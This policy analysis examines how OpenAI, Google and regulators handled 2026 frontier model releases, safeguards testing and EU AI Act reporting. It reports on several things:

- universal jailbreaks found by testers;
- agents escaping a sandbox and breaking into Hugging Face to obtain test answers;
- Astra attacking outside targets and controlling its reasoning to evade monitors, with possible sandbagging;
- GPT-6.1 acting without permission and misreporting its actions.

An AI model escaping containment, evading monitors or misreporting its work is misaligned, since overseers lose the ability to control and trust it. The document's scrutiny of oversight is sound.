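OpenAI said that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work during the preview, especially in cybersecurity. It wanted to learn from those companies whether ordinary users could still do their work, and to use their feedback to reduce unnecessary blocks and delays. That is a reasonable use of an early stage, but 20 approved companies could represent only a small part of OpenAI's users. They were also unlikely to try to misuse the model, so OpenAI could learn little from the preview about how well the safeguards would withstand attackers.

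Early access under the executive order is also meant to help protect critical infrastructure. A defender with a two-week head start can find some flaws, but the owners of the affected software then have to write, test and install fixes. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. OpenAI didn't name its 20 partners in the announcement, so readers could not tell how many ran critical systems.

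### What changed before the general release

OpenAI published a system card at the start of the preview and, as promised, an updated one for the general release. The two documents are the best public evidence of what happened in between.

Much of the work on safeguards was complete before the preview. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company had used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. It tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model succeeded on 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI added further defences. This shows that OpenAI could stop an attack it knew about, but gives less assurance about attacks it had not found.

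The second document, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), includes a passage on how cautious Sol's cybersecurity safeguards are. OpenAI said that they blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of previous models. It admitted that this could inconvenience harmless users, gave them an easy way to retry a blocked request on a less capable model, and promised to reduce the inconvenience over time, without setting a date. The preview card has no such passage, which suggests that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview, though it may have made some of the changes earlier.

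By another measure, the safeguards hardly changed. OpenAI tests its monitoring system on a set of deliberately difficult examples and reports recall, the share of risky examples that the system catches. Overall recall for cybersecurity was 81.6% in the June card and 80.6% in the July card. Recall for users' prompts rose from 71.6% to 74.9%, while recall for the model's answers fell from 81.0% to 79.8%. Because the examples are so difficult, these results don't show how much harmful activity gets through in normal use. They also don't indicate that the monitor became better at recognising dangerous requests in those two weeks.

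The July card also includes results from outside testers. Four private organisations had attacked the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI said it had dealt with all their findings before launch. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI released the model anyway and said that testing would continue.

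The institute's testers had advantages that real attackers lack. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations, and they could see immediately whether a classifier had flagged them. An ordinary attacker would therefore find it harder to get past the safeguards than the testers did.

Even so, GPT-5.6 went on general sale after testers had repeatedly broken its safeguards for long tasks, while the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 over a jailbreak with apparently minor results. The same institute had not reliably got Fable 5 to complete a long malicious task. The model behind Fable 5 was probably better at hacking, which would make a jailbreak of it more dangerous, and the government may have had secret evidence in either case. But nobody outside the government can check whether it applied the same standard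 to both.

### No duty to act on findings

The executive order did not require OpenAI to change GPT-5.6 in response to government tests. It directs officials to share their assessments of models' abilities with developers "as appropriate", but does not require developers to act on them. If CAISI had found a serious jailbreak on 5 July, OpenAI could legally have released the model on 9 July without fixing it. The White House official's statement that the timing was entirely up to the company supports this reading.

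The changes OpenAI described publicly followed reports from its private testers and the UK institute. No public evidence shows what CAISI found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. According to the contents list OpenAI published, the system card for the previous model, GPT-5.5, had a section on CAISI's evaluation of the model's cyber abilities. The corresponding part of the GPT-5.6 card has sections on the UK institute and the security company Irregular, but none on CAISI. The public therefore learned less about the government's tests than it did with GPT-5.5, even though the government had a larger role in this release.

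OpenAI based its decision to release the model on its own safety framework. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed a confidential report on the safeguards and made a recommendation, and the company then concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI did not announce any commitments like the specific ones Anthropic had made to the Commerce Department to get the controls on Fable 5 lifted.

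OpenAI and the government could have agreed before 26 June that OpenAI would block any universal jailbreak CAISI found before the general release, or publish its reasons for not doing so. This agreement would not have required a licence. It would have been voluntary, like the rest of the preview, but people could have checked afterwards whether OpenAI had kept it.

### No rule for later updates

The executive order also does not cover what happens after release. Its access period is tied to the first release of a model to trusted partners. If a developer later fine-tunes the model, gives it new tools or loosens its classifiers, the order has no provision for the developer to go back to the government.

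OpenAI promised to reduce the effect of GPT-5.6's safeguards on harmless users, which will probably mean blocking fewer requests. It could do this by training the classifiers to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely, but it could also just lower their sensitivity, which would let more harmful requests through. Officials tested the model with the stricter safeguards, and the order doesn't entitle them to test it again with looser ones. Under California's SB 53, developers themselves define which modifications are substantial enough to require a public report.

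Sacks thought incremental updates should be exempt. He read the framework as applying only to models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and excluding "incremental version numbers of existing models". The order does not contain this distinction. It refers to a threshold, and a modest update could carry a model over it. If the threshold were a score of 80, for example, a model that went from 78 to 81 would cross it. Under Sacks's reading, a developer could go from 60 to 90 in ten small steps without triggering a review. Without the framework, it is impossible to tell which reading the agencies adopted.

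GPT-5.6 shows how hard the distinction is to apply, because it looks like a small improvement over GPT-5.5 on one test and a large one on another. Its name suggests an incremental update, and Irregular found its hacking abilities equal to GPT-5.5's or slightly stronger. In Irregular's test on current software and hardware, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, compared with 11 of 205 for GPT-5.5. The UK institute found a larger difference in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Sol completed in seven of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two of ten. Simulated networks and attacks of this kind are simpler than real ones. The government asked for a restricted release, so it evidently did not treat the version number as decisive.

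### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI also has access to unreleased models through separate agreements with developers. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their frontier models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024, and AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026) reports that the parties had renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Some tests take place in classified settings.

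These agreements are in some ways broader than the executive order. They cover biological and chemical risks as well as hacking, and do not depend on a classified threshold. They also give CAISI access to models after deployment, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. This is the only arrangement under which the government might examine an update to a released model. But CAISI can do this only if it knows that the model has changed and has staff free to test it again.

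By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The total is evidence that developers cooperate, but it doesn't measure how often an evaluation led them to change or delay a model. CAISI may have influenced releases in ways that stayed confidential. In the Fable 5 case, its favourable view of the safeguards probably helped end the suspension.

CAISI's agreements do not let it block a release, order a change or withdraw a model. Developers may share more with testers who cannot punish them, but they can also ignore a bad result. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which showed with Fable 5 that it was prepared to use export controls against a model. The department can therefore advise a developer through CAISI or force it to withdraw a model, but it has no settled procedure for intermediate steps, such as requiring a better classifier within 30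 days.

CAISI's limited capacity is also a problem. The Next Web described the agency, which is meant to be central to US model testing, as fragile and noted that its head had resigned after three months. A small agency that must test new models from five developers will struggle to re-examine old ones as well.

### OpenAI's case for mandatory testing

On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for stricter rules than the order contains. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI's strategy paper proposed a binding national safety framework, independent audits, whistleblower protections, and mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not individual companies, should make decisions about AI safety.

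Three weeks later, OpenAI objected to restricted launches like GPT-5.6's becoming the norm. The two positions are compatible, since a developer can accept a compulsory test with known rules and still object to officials approving its customers one by one. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in both. The Decoder points out that compulsory testing would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheaper Chinese open-weight models out of the US market. This is a reason to examine how such a law would treat smaller developers, but it does not make testing less useful.

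The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) likewise says the voluntary framework could become the basis for fuller federal oversight, and advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If Congress made the access period compulsory but changed nothing else, the government would be guaranteed to see each covered model before its release. It still couldn't require the developer to fix the problems it found, and the developer could change the model the day after launch without telling anyone. A law that closed those gaps would have to define which findings require a change, how long the developer has to make it, and which later updates need a new test.

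## GPT-6 Astra: released in stages, and its successor withheld

No law obliged OpenAI to fix what testers found in GPT-5.6. For more dangerous models, OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release, not just a promise to add them later. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra under this policy in August 2026. In September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for not meeting the company's safety standards. Both decisions slowed OpenAI down, but OpenAI itself decided how much safety was enough.

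### What the Critical threshold requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

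A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, all without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. A model this capable could do damage before any customer used it, for instance by attacking other companies' systems during a test. An intruder could also steal its weights.

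The 2025 framework did not specify the safeguards for Critical models. It required OpenAI to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. The company was deferring safety work, much as Anthropic did when it promised to define ASL-4.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework also has a clause about competition, the problem that led Anthropic to withdraw its commitment to pause. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI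 did not invoke this clause in its August and September announcements about Astra.

### From the July break-in to the September release

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and on a more capable unreleased model, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

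OpenAI said Astra had no part in the break-in, but the incident delayed the model. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, which interrupted some of Astra's training. It used the time to isolate its research computers better and monitor more of what its models did.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and planned tests by government agencies and safety organisations. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). By contrast, the government had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

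OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the new controls. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. Many Astra experiments were still on hold, as was the company's largest planned training run, for later versions of the model. That run resumed on 28 August.

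On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. In a test on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in browser software, the model also found and used two that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it broke through the defences of a well-protected browser and operating system.

OpenAI staged the release by user group and by capability, beginning on 3 September. Organisations in Daybreak, its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, got the model first, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying users and API customers would follow within days. OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

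The release came two days after the finding, but OpenAI had been working on the safeguards for at least four weeks by then. It is not entirely clear whether the company followed its framework exactly. It continued some development of Astra under the stricter controls instead of halting it all. If those controls count as the missing Critical standard, OpenAI had met the condition for continuing. But on 18 August it still described the update to the framework as future work, and its 1 September announcement did not mention a new version. OpenAI therefore worked out what a Critical model needed while preparing one for release, and outsiders had no earlier standard to compare the result with.

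### The evidence for release

OpenAI based its case largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the table, the refusal rates come from the 1 September announcement and the other results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Higher is better in the first row, and lower is better in the rest.

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused disallowed cyber requests | 59% | 91.5% | Prompts designed as jailbreaks |
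| Attacked a decoy planted near its assigned target | 55.4% | 0% | The hardest hacking tasks, with no cyber safeguards |
| Tried to get past a supervising AI system that had blocked it | 5% | 0% | Simulated office work |
| Looked for a way around a warning | 64% | 19% | Mostly low-stakes situations |
| Received a flag for serious misbehaviour | 73 tasks | 34 tasks | 54,218 simulations based on employees' past coding tasks |

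The refusal rates show a real improvement, but the size of the gap depends on how OpenAI built the test. According to the system card, the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected those earlier models to score badly. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise familiar tricks. Astra did not refuse 8.5% of the requests, but the tests left out the classifiers that protect the released product, which would probably have stopped some of them. The framework requires OpenAI to set a required level of effectiveness for each safeguard. The announcement gives Astra's 91.5% refusal rate but not the level it had to reach.

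OpenAI built the decoy test after the break-in at Hugging Face. The test gave the model nearly impossible hacking tasks and placed an easier target in the surrounding system. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. Astra never attacked it, though it solved only 1.3% of the assigned tasks. OpenAI said it had not trained the model on similar decoys but had penalised cheating in other tasks. The result is good evidence of how Astra behaves in this kind of situation, but the test used only two decoy services.

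The simulated coding tasks are closer to ordinary work. Astra received less than half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, although flags for searching for passwords and other credentials were more common. Its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs. However, OpenAI identified misbehaviour by examining the models' written reasoning, and its other tests showed that Astra's reasoning reveals less. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to misbehaviour that OpenAI missed.

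An outside test had a similar result. The security company Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that the models had to read. It estimated that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios with Astra, which had its safeguards on, and in 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI knew was unresolved

Models like Astra write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before answering. Monitors read it for signs that the model is cheating or planning something it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, admitted that this monitoring had become harder with Astra. The model often wrote less and left out evidence a monitor would need.

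Astra could also control what it wrote in its reasoning. In one test, OpenAI told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, while solving an unrelated problem. When the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-5.5 followed the rule only 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed it 60.9% of the time. The rules were harmless, but a model with this skill could also leave out the thoughts that a monitor is looking for.

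OpenAI then told Astra to sabotage a simulated version of the company's systems and hide what it was doing. The model sometimes evaded monitors that had access only to its reasoning. Monitors that also had access to its actions did much better, and the most sensitive of these caught nearly every attempt. Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because it looks like genuine failure. If Astra tried to sandbag covertly, OpenAI wrote in the system card, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, was "very worried" that the model was already sandbagging on safety tasks it disliked, Transformer reported.

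OpenAI answered that a model's alignment matters more than monitoring, and that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. This argument is partly circular, because developers use monitoring to find out whether a model is aligned. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that some of the apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. For example, a model that recognises a decoy as a test would leave it alone regardless of how it might behave elsewhere.

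The UK's AI Security Institute found behaviour that OpenAI's decoy test had missed. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, mainly by trying to plant harmful code in software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often identified the setting as a possible simulation, and the institute did not know how far this explained the model's behaviour. In a separate test, the institute found no sabotage of AI safety research.

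OpenAI published these results at launch without comparable figures for its earlier models. The institute supplied the comparison on 28 September, when Astra had been in use for over three weeks. Its study found that Astra carried out such simulated attacks significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, according to AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026). Astra can behave better than Sol in most situations and worse in this one, but this is the situation most like the Hugging Face break-in.

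Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for only three days. In one simulation, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo also found that Astra's reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI also expected the safeguards to block too much at first. They could stop defensive security work, long-running tasks and some work with no obvious connection to hacking. A user of ChatGPT or Codex might have to approve an action before the model continued, while a task sent through the API would stop. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that agencies and businesses trying to fix their own vulnerabilities would lose some help. As with Fable 5, the developer chose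 to make its unfinished safeguards too strict and loosen them later.

### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI announced four main changes in advance:

- It would give more cybersecurity professionals access to Astra's advanced abilities through a tier of its trusted-access programme called Daybreak Blue.
- It would adjust the safeguards to interrupt less legitimate work.
- It would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, and to suit more capable models.
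- It would not accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", unless it had new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to other situations.

None of these promises had a fixed date. The promise about monitoring matters most because it is the only one that could stop a later release, but OpenAI did not define the limit. It planned to say more "in the coming months". If OpenAI had promised, for example, not to release a model that controlled its reasoning more than 70% of the time in the test where Astra scored 60.9%, anyone could have checked the next system card to see whether it kept that promise. As written, the promise lets OpenAI set the limit after seeing the next model's results.

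Most of the changes OpenAI recorded in the system card during September were to the document itself. On 9 September it stated more clearly that finding no failures in a test does not prove a model reliable elsewhere. On 29 September it added an appendix on "dots", a new product whose always-on agents run on Astra. The product expanded what the released model could do unattended, less than four weeks after the model's launch. Unlike the June executive order, the Preparedness Framework covers such changes if they make the existing safety reports inapplicable, but OpenAI judges whether they do.

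### GPT-6.1 withheld, GPT-6.2 released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported its actions.

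GPT-6.1 was an improvement in other respects, as it wrote better and was less likely to give up on hard tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits. An agent has to work through some obstacles to be useful, but one that never stops may treat a security rule as just another obstacle. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the company hoped to reuse the base model for later GPT-6 models.

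OpenAI could have deferred the fixes by releasing GPT-6.1 on schedule with a list of known faults and a promise to correct them by December. Because it waited, customers did not come to depend on a faulty version that OpenAI would then have had to withdraw, as had happened with GPT-4o. Withholding the model was also less disruptive than it might have been, since customers still had GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI was dealing with a separate failure at the time. On 20 September a research model in training, which was not GPT-6.1, used a network misconfiguration to reach a public chatbot, despite being meant to have no internet access. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Mint reports that the training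 run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. If this was one of the most serious alerts, staff missed the 30-minute target that OpenAI had published in August. The company then halted training and testing of its most powerful models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. OpenAI also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

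On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had by then cut off internet access for models in training. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in through its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. But much of this monitoring dated from August, so it does not explain why GPT-6.2 passed where GPT-6.1 had failed.

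The evidence on GPT-6.2 itself is mixed. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card as saying that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Leaving out an obstacle is less serious than inventing a result, but honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 had fallen short. OpenAI described GPT-6.1's faults without giving its scores or the standard it had missed, so outsiders can't tell how much GPT-6.2 improved on it.

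OpenAI made some changes to offset other weaknesses. It adjusted what the model refuses after finding that the model resisted jailbreaks less well. It also planned to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller, separately approved group under the name Daybreak Red. These measures restrict what users can get from the model but do not make it more honest about its own work.

GPT-6.2 was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI had promised not to accept further decline of this kind beyond a limit, but it gave no figure, so nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.2 passed that limit. Mowshowitz argues that similar test scores from a model that recognises tests more often are a sign of regression. That seems right if the model behaves differently when it notices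 a test, which is hard to establish by testing.

### Google's limited release of Gemini 4 Argon

Google was more restrictive with Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. It kept its most powerful model from the public and gave access to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google voluntarily gave the US government early access and would collect testers' feedback before a wider release. Paid API customers and subscribers to its AI Ultra plan were to get access next, but *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports no confirmed date for a general launch.

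OpenAI had let most paying customers use Astra within days and held back only its strongest cyber abilities. That approach relies on classifiers and refusals to block those abilities, so a good jailbreak could defeat it. Google's first stage relied more on limiting who had access, so fewer people could have exploited a weakness in the safeguards. Having no public launch date also left Google freer to act on what testers found. But ordinary customers had to wait, and a small group of security experts could tell Google little about how the safeguards would affect those customers.

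### Safety reviews and models that stay inside the company

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages of development. During research, models run in isolated environments without live internet access. During internal deployment, employees use them for practical work, and during external deployment, customers get access to them. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI said that its new requirements had slowed releases.

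OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. It trusts a model least during training, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring at that stage. Employees can later connect the model to the internet, company messages, code and internal systems, and safety then depends much more on the model's own behaviour. The post says only that the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" examine the company's decisions, and it does not describe a review by anyone with the power to overrule OpenAI.

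The review before internal deployment matters because a company may still use a model that it withholds from the public. Transformer warns that an employee could misuse a version without guardrails, that an outsider could steal it, and that a model that helps write its successors' code could quietly corrupt the research. By July, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and OpenAI had greatly increased the share of computing power it used for the same purpose. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the Hugging Face break-in to an aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers.

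OpenAI has taken some of these dangers into account. Before employees could use Astra widely, the model had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted access. GPT-6.2 was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for speeding up AI research, which the company's 2025 framework compares to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The framework requires only stronger security at that threshold, but the GPT-6.2 system card also discusses how a model might alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments.

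Outsiders usually learn about such problems through a release. California's transparency reports and the access period in the June executive order are both tied to a release, so they might not apply if a company withholds a model but keeps using it internally. The public knows a good deal about the faults of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, and much less about those of GPT-6.1.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine models at these earlier stages. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but said the terms fell short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two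 reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

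## The EU AI Act: changes approved in advance and commitments made binding

OpenAI picked the outsiders who examine its unreleased models and agreed the terms with them by contract. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. The Act allows advance approval of later changes only for certain high-risk uses of AI. A company that sells AI for those uses can describe future changes at the first assessment and then make them without a new one. This rule does not cover frontier models as such. Their developers report to the Commission's AI Office at release and again when a model changes. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can make a developer's promise to fix it legally binding.

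### Planned changes to high-risk systems

According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the act's high-risk systems include those for biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI inside some regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements.

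A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives two examples: a change of operating system or software architecture that may affect compliance, and a change in the system's purpose. A system that keeps learning from use might change every day, so reassessing it after each change would be unworkable. The act therefore makes an exception in paragraph 4 of *Article 43*. Changes to such a system and its performance are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and included them in the technical documentation.

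A hypothetical program ranks job applicants and learns from recruiters' decisions. At the first assessment, its provider documents that the ranking will adjust every week and that the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women will stay within two percentage points. Weekly adjustments within that limit need no new assessment. If the gap grows to five points, the program has changed in a way the provider did not describe, and the exception no longer applies. If the provider starts selling the program as a way to choose staff for dismissal, its purpose has changed and the provider must assess it as a new system.

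This is a pre-commitment because the provider sets the limits before it knows what the system will learn. The protection it gives depends on who checks the plan. For most of the listed uses, including employment and education, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so the provider in the example would be approving its own plan. Biometric systems need an outside assessor if the provider has not fully applied the official technical standards.

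The wording also leaves some doubt about how closely anyone must examine the planned changes. Article 43 requires the provider to determine and document them, while the recital adds that the conformity assessment must cover them. If documenting them is enough, a provider could list a very wide range of possible changes and test only a few.

A frontier developer can't use this exception to get future versions of a general-purpose model approved, because the act regulates those models in a separate chapter. The rule could still affect a company that builds recruitment software on GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI changed Astra in a way that might affect the software's compliance, the company could need a new assessment even though OpenAI made the change.

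The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the main requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the sections on classification, requirements and providers' duties. Article 43 is in a different section, but its exception has little practical use until there are requirements to assess a system against, so nobody has experience yet of how well it works.

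Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption could discourage improvements, because redesigning an old system to make it safer may bring it under the full requirements.

### What frontier developers report, and when

The act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's safety chapter in full.

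A developer that signs the code must assess a model fully before putting it on the market, and may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It then explains this decision to the AI Office in a Model Report, which has to include:

- what the model can do, which versions are on offer and the system instructions they receive
- why the risks are acceptable, how large a safety margin the developer allowed, and which foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail
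- the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the safeguards and their known limitations
- any available reports by outside evaluators
- developments that affect the wider risk, such as a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to read

The list of conditions that would undermine the developer's reasoning works like a conditional promise. A developer might write that its case fails if anyone finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. If someone finds one, the developer must update the report. OpenAI's promise not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" would be easier to check in this form, at least for the AI Office, because OpenAI would have to describe the limit before release.

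The report also covers the next six months, including how the developer expects to develop the model further and which safeguards it intends to add to future versions. But the code's preamble specifies that the AI Office will understand information about future developments "as subject to change". If a developer told the AI Office that a better classifier was coming in March and then dropped the plan in February, dropping the plan would therefore not in itself break the code.

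The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for release. The deadline for the update depends on the cause.

| What happens | What the developer must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires an update | Repeat the full assessment and update the report | Before the change reaches the market |
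| An incident, new research or a change in use weakens its case | The same | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Six months pass, and the model is among its most capable on the market | Send an updated report | Every six months |
| It confirms an updated report | Give the AI Office access | Within five business days |

The six-month rule does not apply if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if another model will replace it as the developer's most capable within a month, or if it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a model the developer has already assessed.

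The code is stronger on deliberate changes than the US executive order of June 2026, which has no provision for updates after release. The code lists further training and access to additional tools as examples of changes that can require an updated assessment. Before launching a product like OpenAI's "dots" agents, a developer following the code would have to consider whether the product undermined the original case for the model and, if it did, complete the new assessment before the launch. However, the developer still makes that decision and can avoid the extra work by concluding that a change is not material. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices" and would meaningfully improve safety if enough developers adopted it.

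Serious incidents have stricter deadlines. A developer must send the AI Office a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These deadlines also start when the developer thinks it reasonably likely that its model caused the harm.

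### Whether a late report lets a developer sell first and finish later

The code allows a developer to send the full Model Report up to 15 business days late so that paperwork does not hold up a launch. This is allowed only if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer sends an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for going ahead and any developments that affect the wider risk. The test results, samples, descriptions of safeguards and outside evaluators' reports can follow in the full report.

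For example, a developer that releases a model on Monday 5 October 2026 could send the interim report that day and the rest by Monday 26 October. Customers would have the model for three weeks before the AI Office had the evidence.

Even when the report is delayed, the code requires the developer to complete the full assessment and find the risks acceptable before putting the model on the market. A developer that launched on 5 October with half its tests unfinished would break the code even if it submitted a complete report on 26 October.

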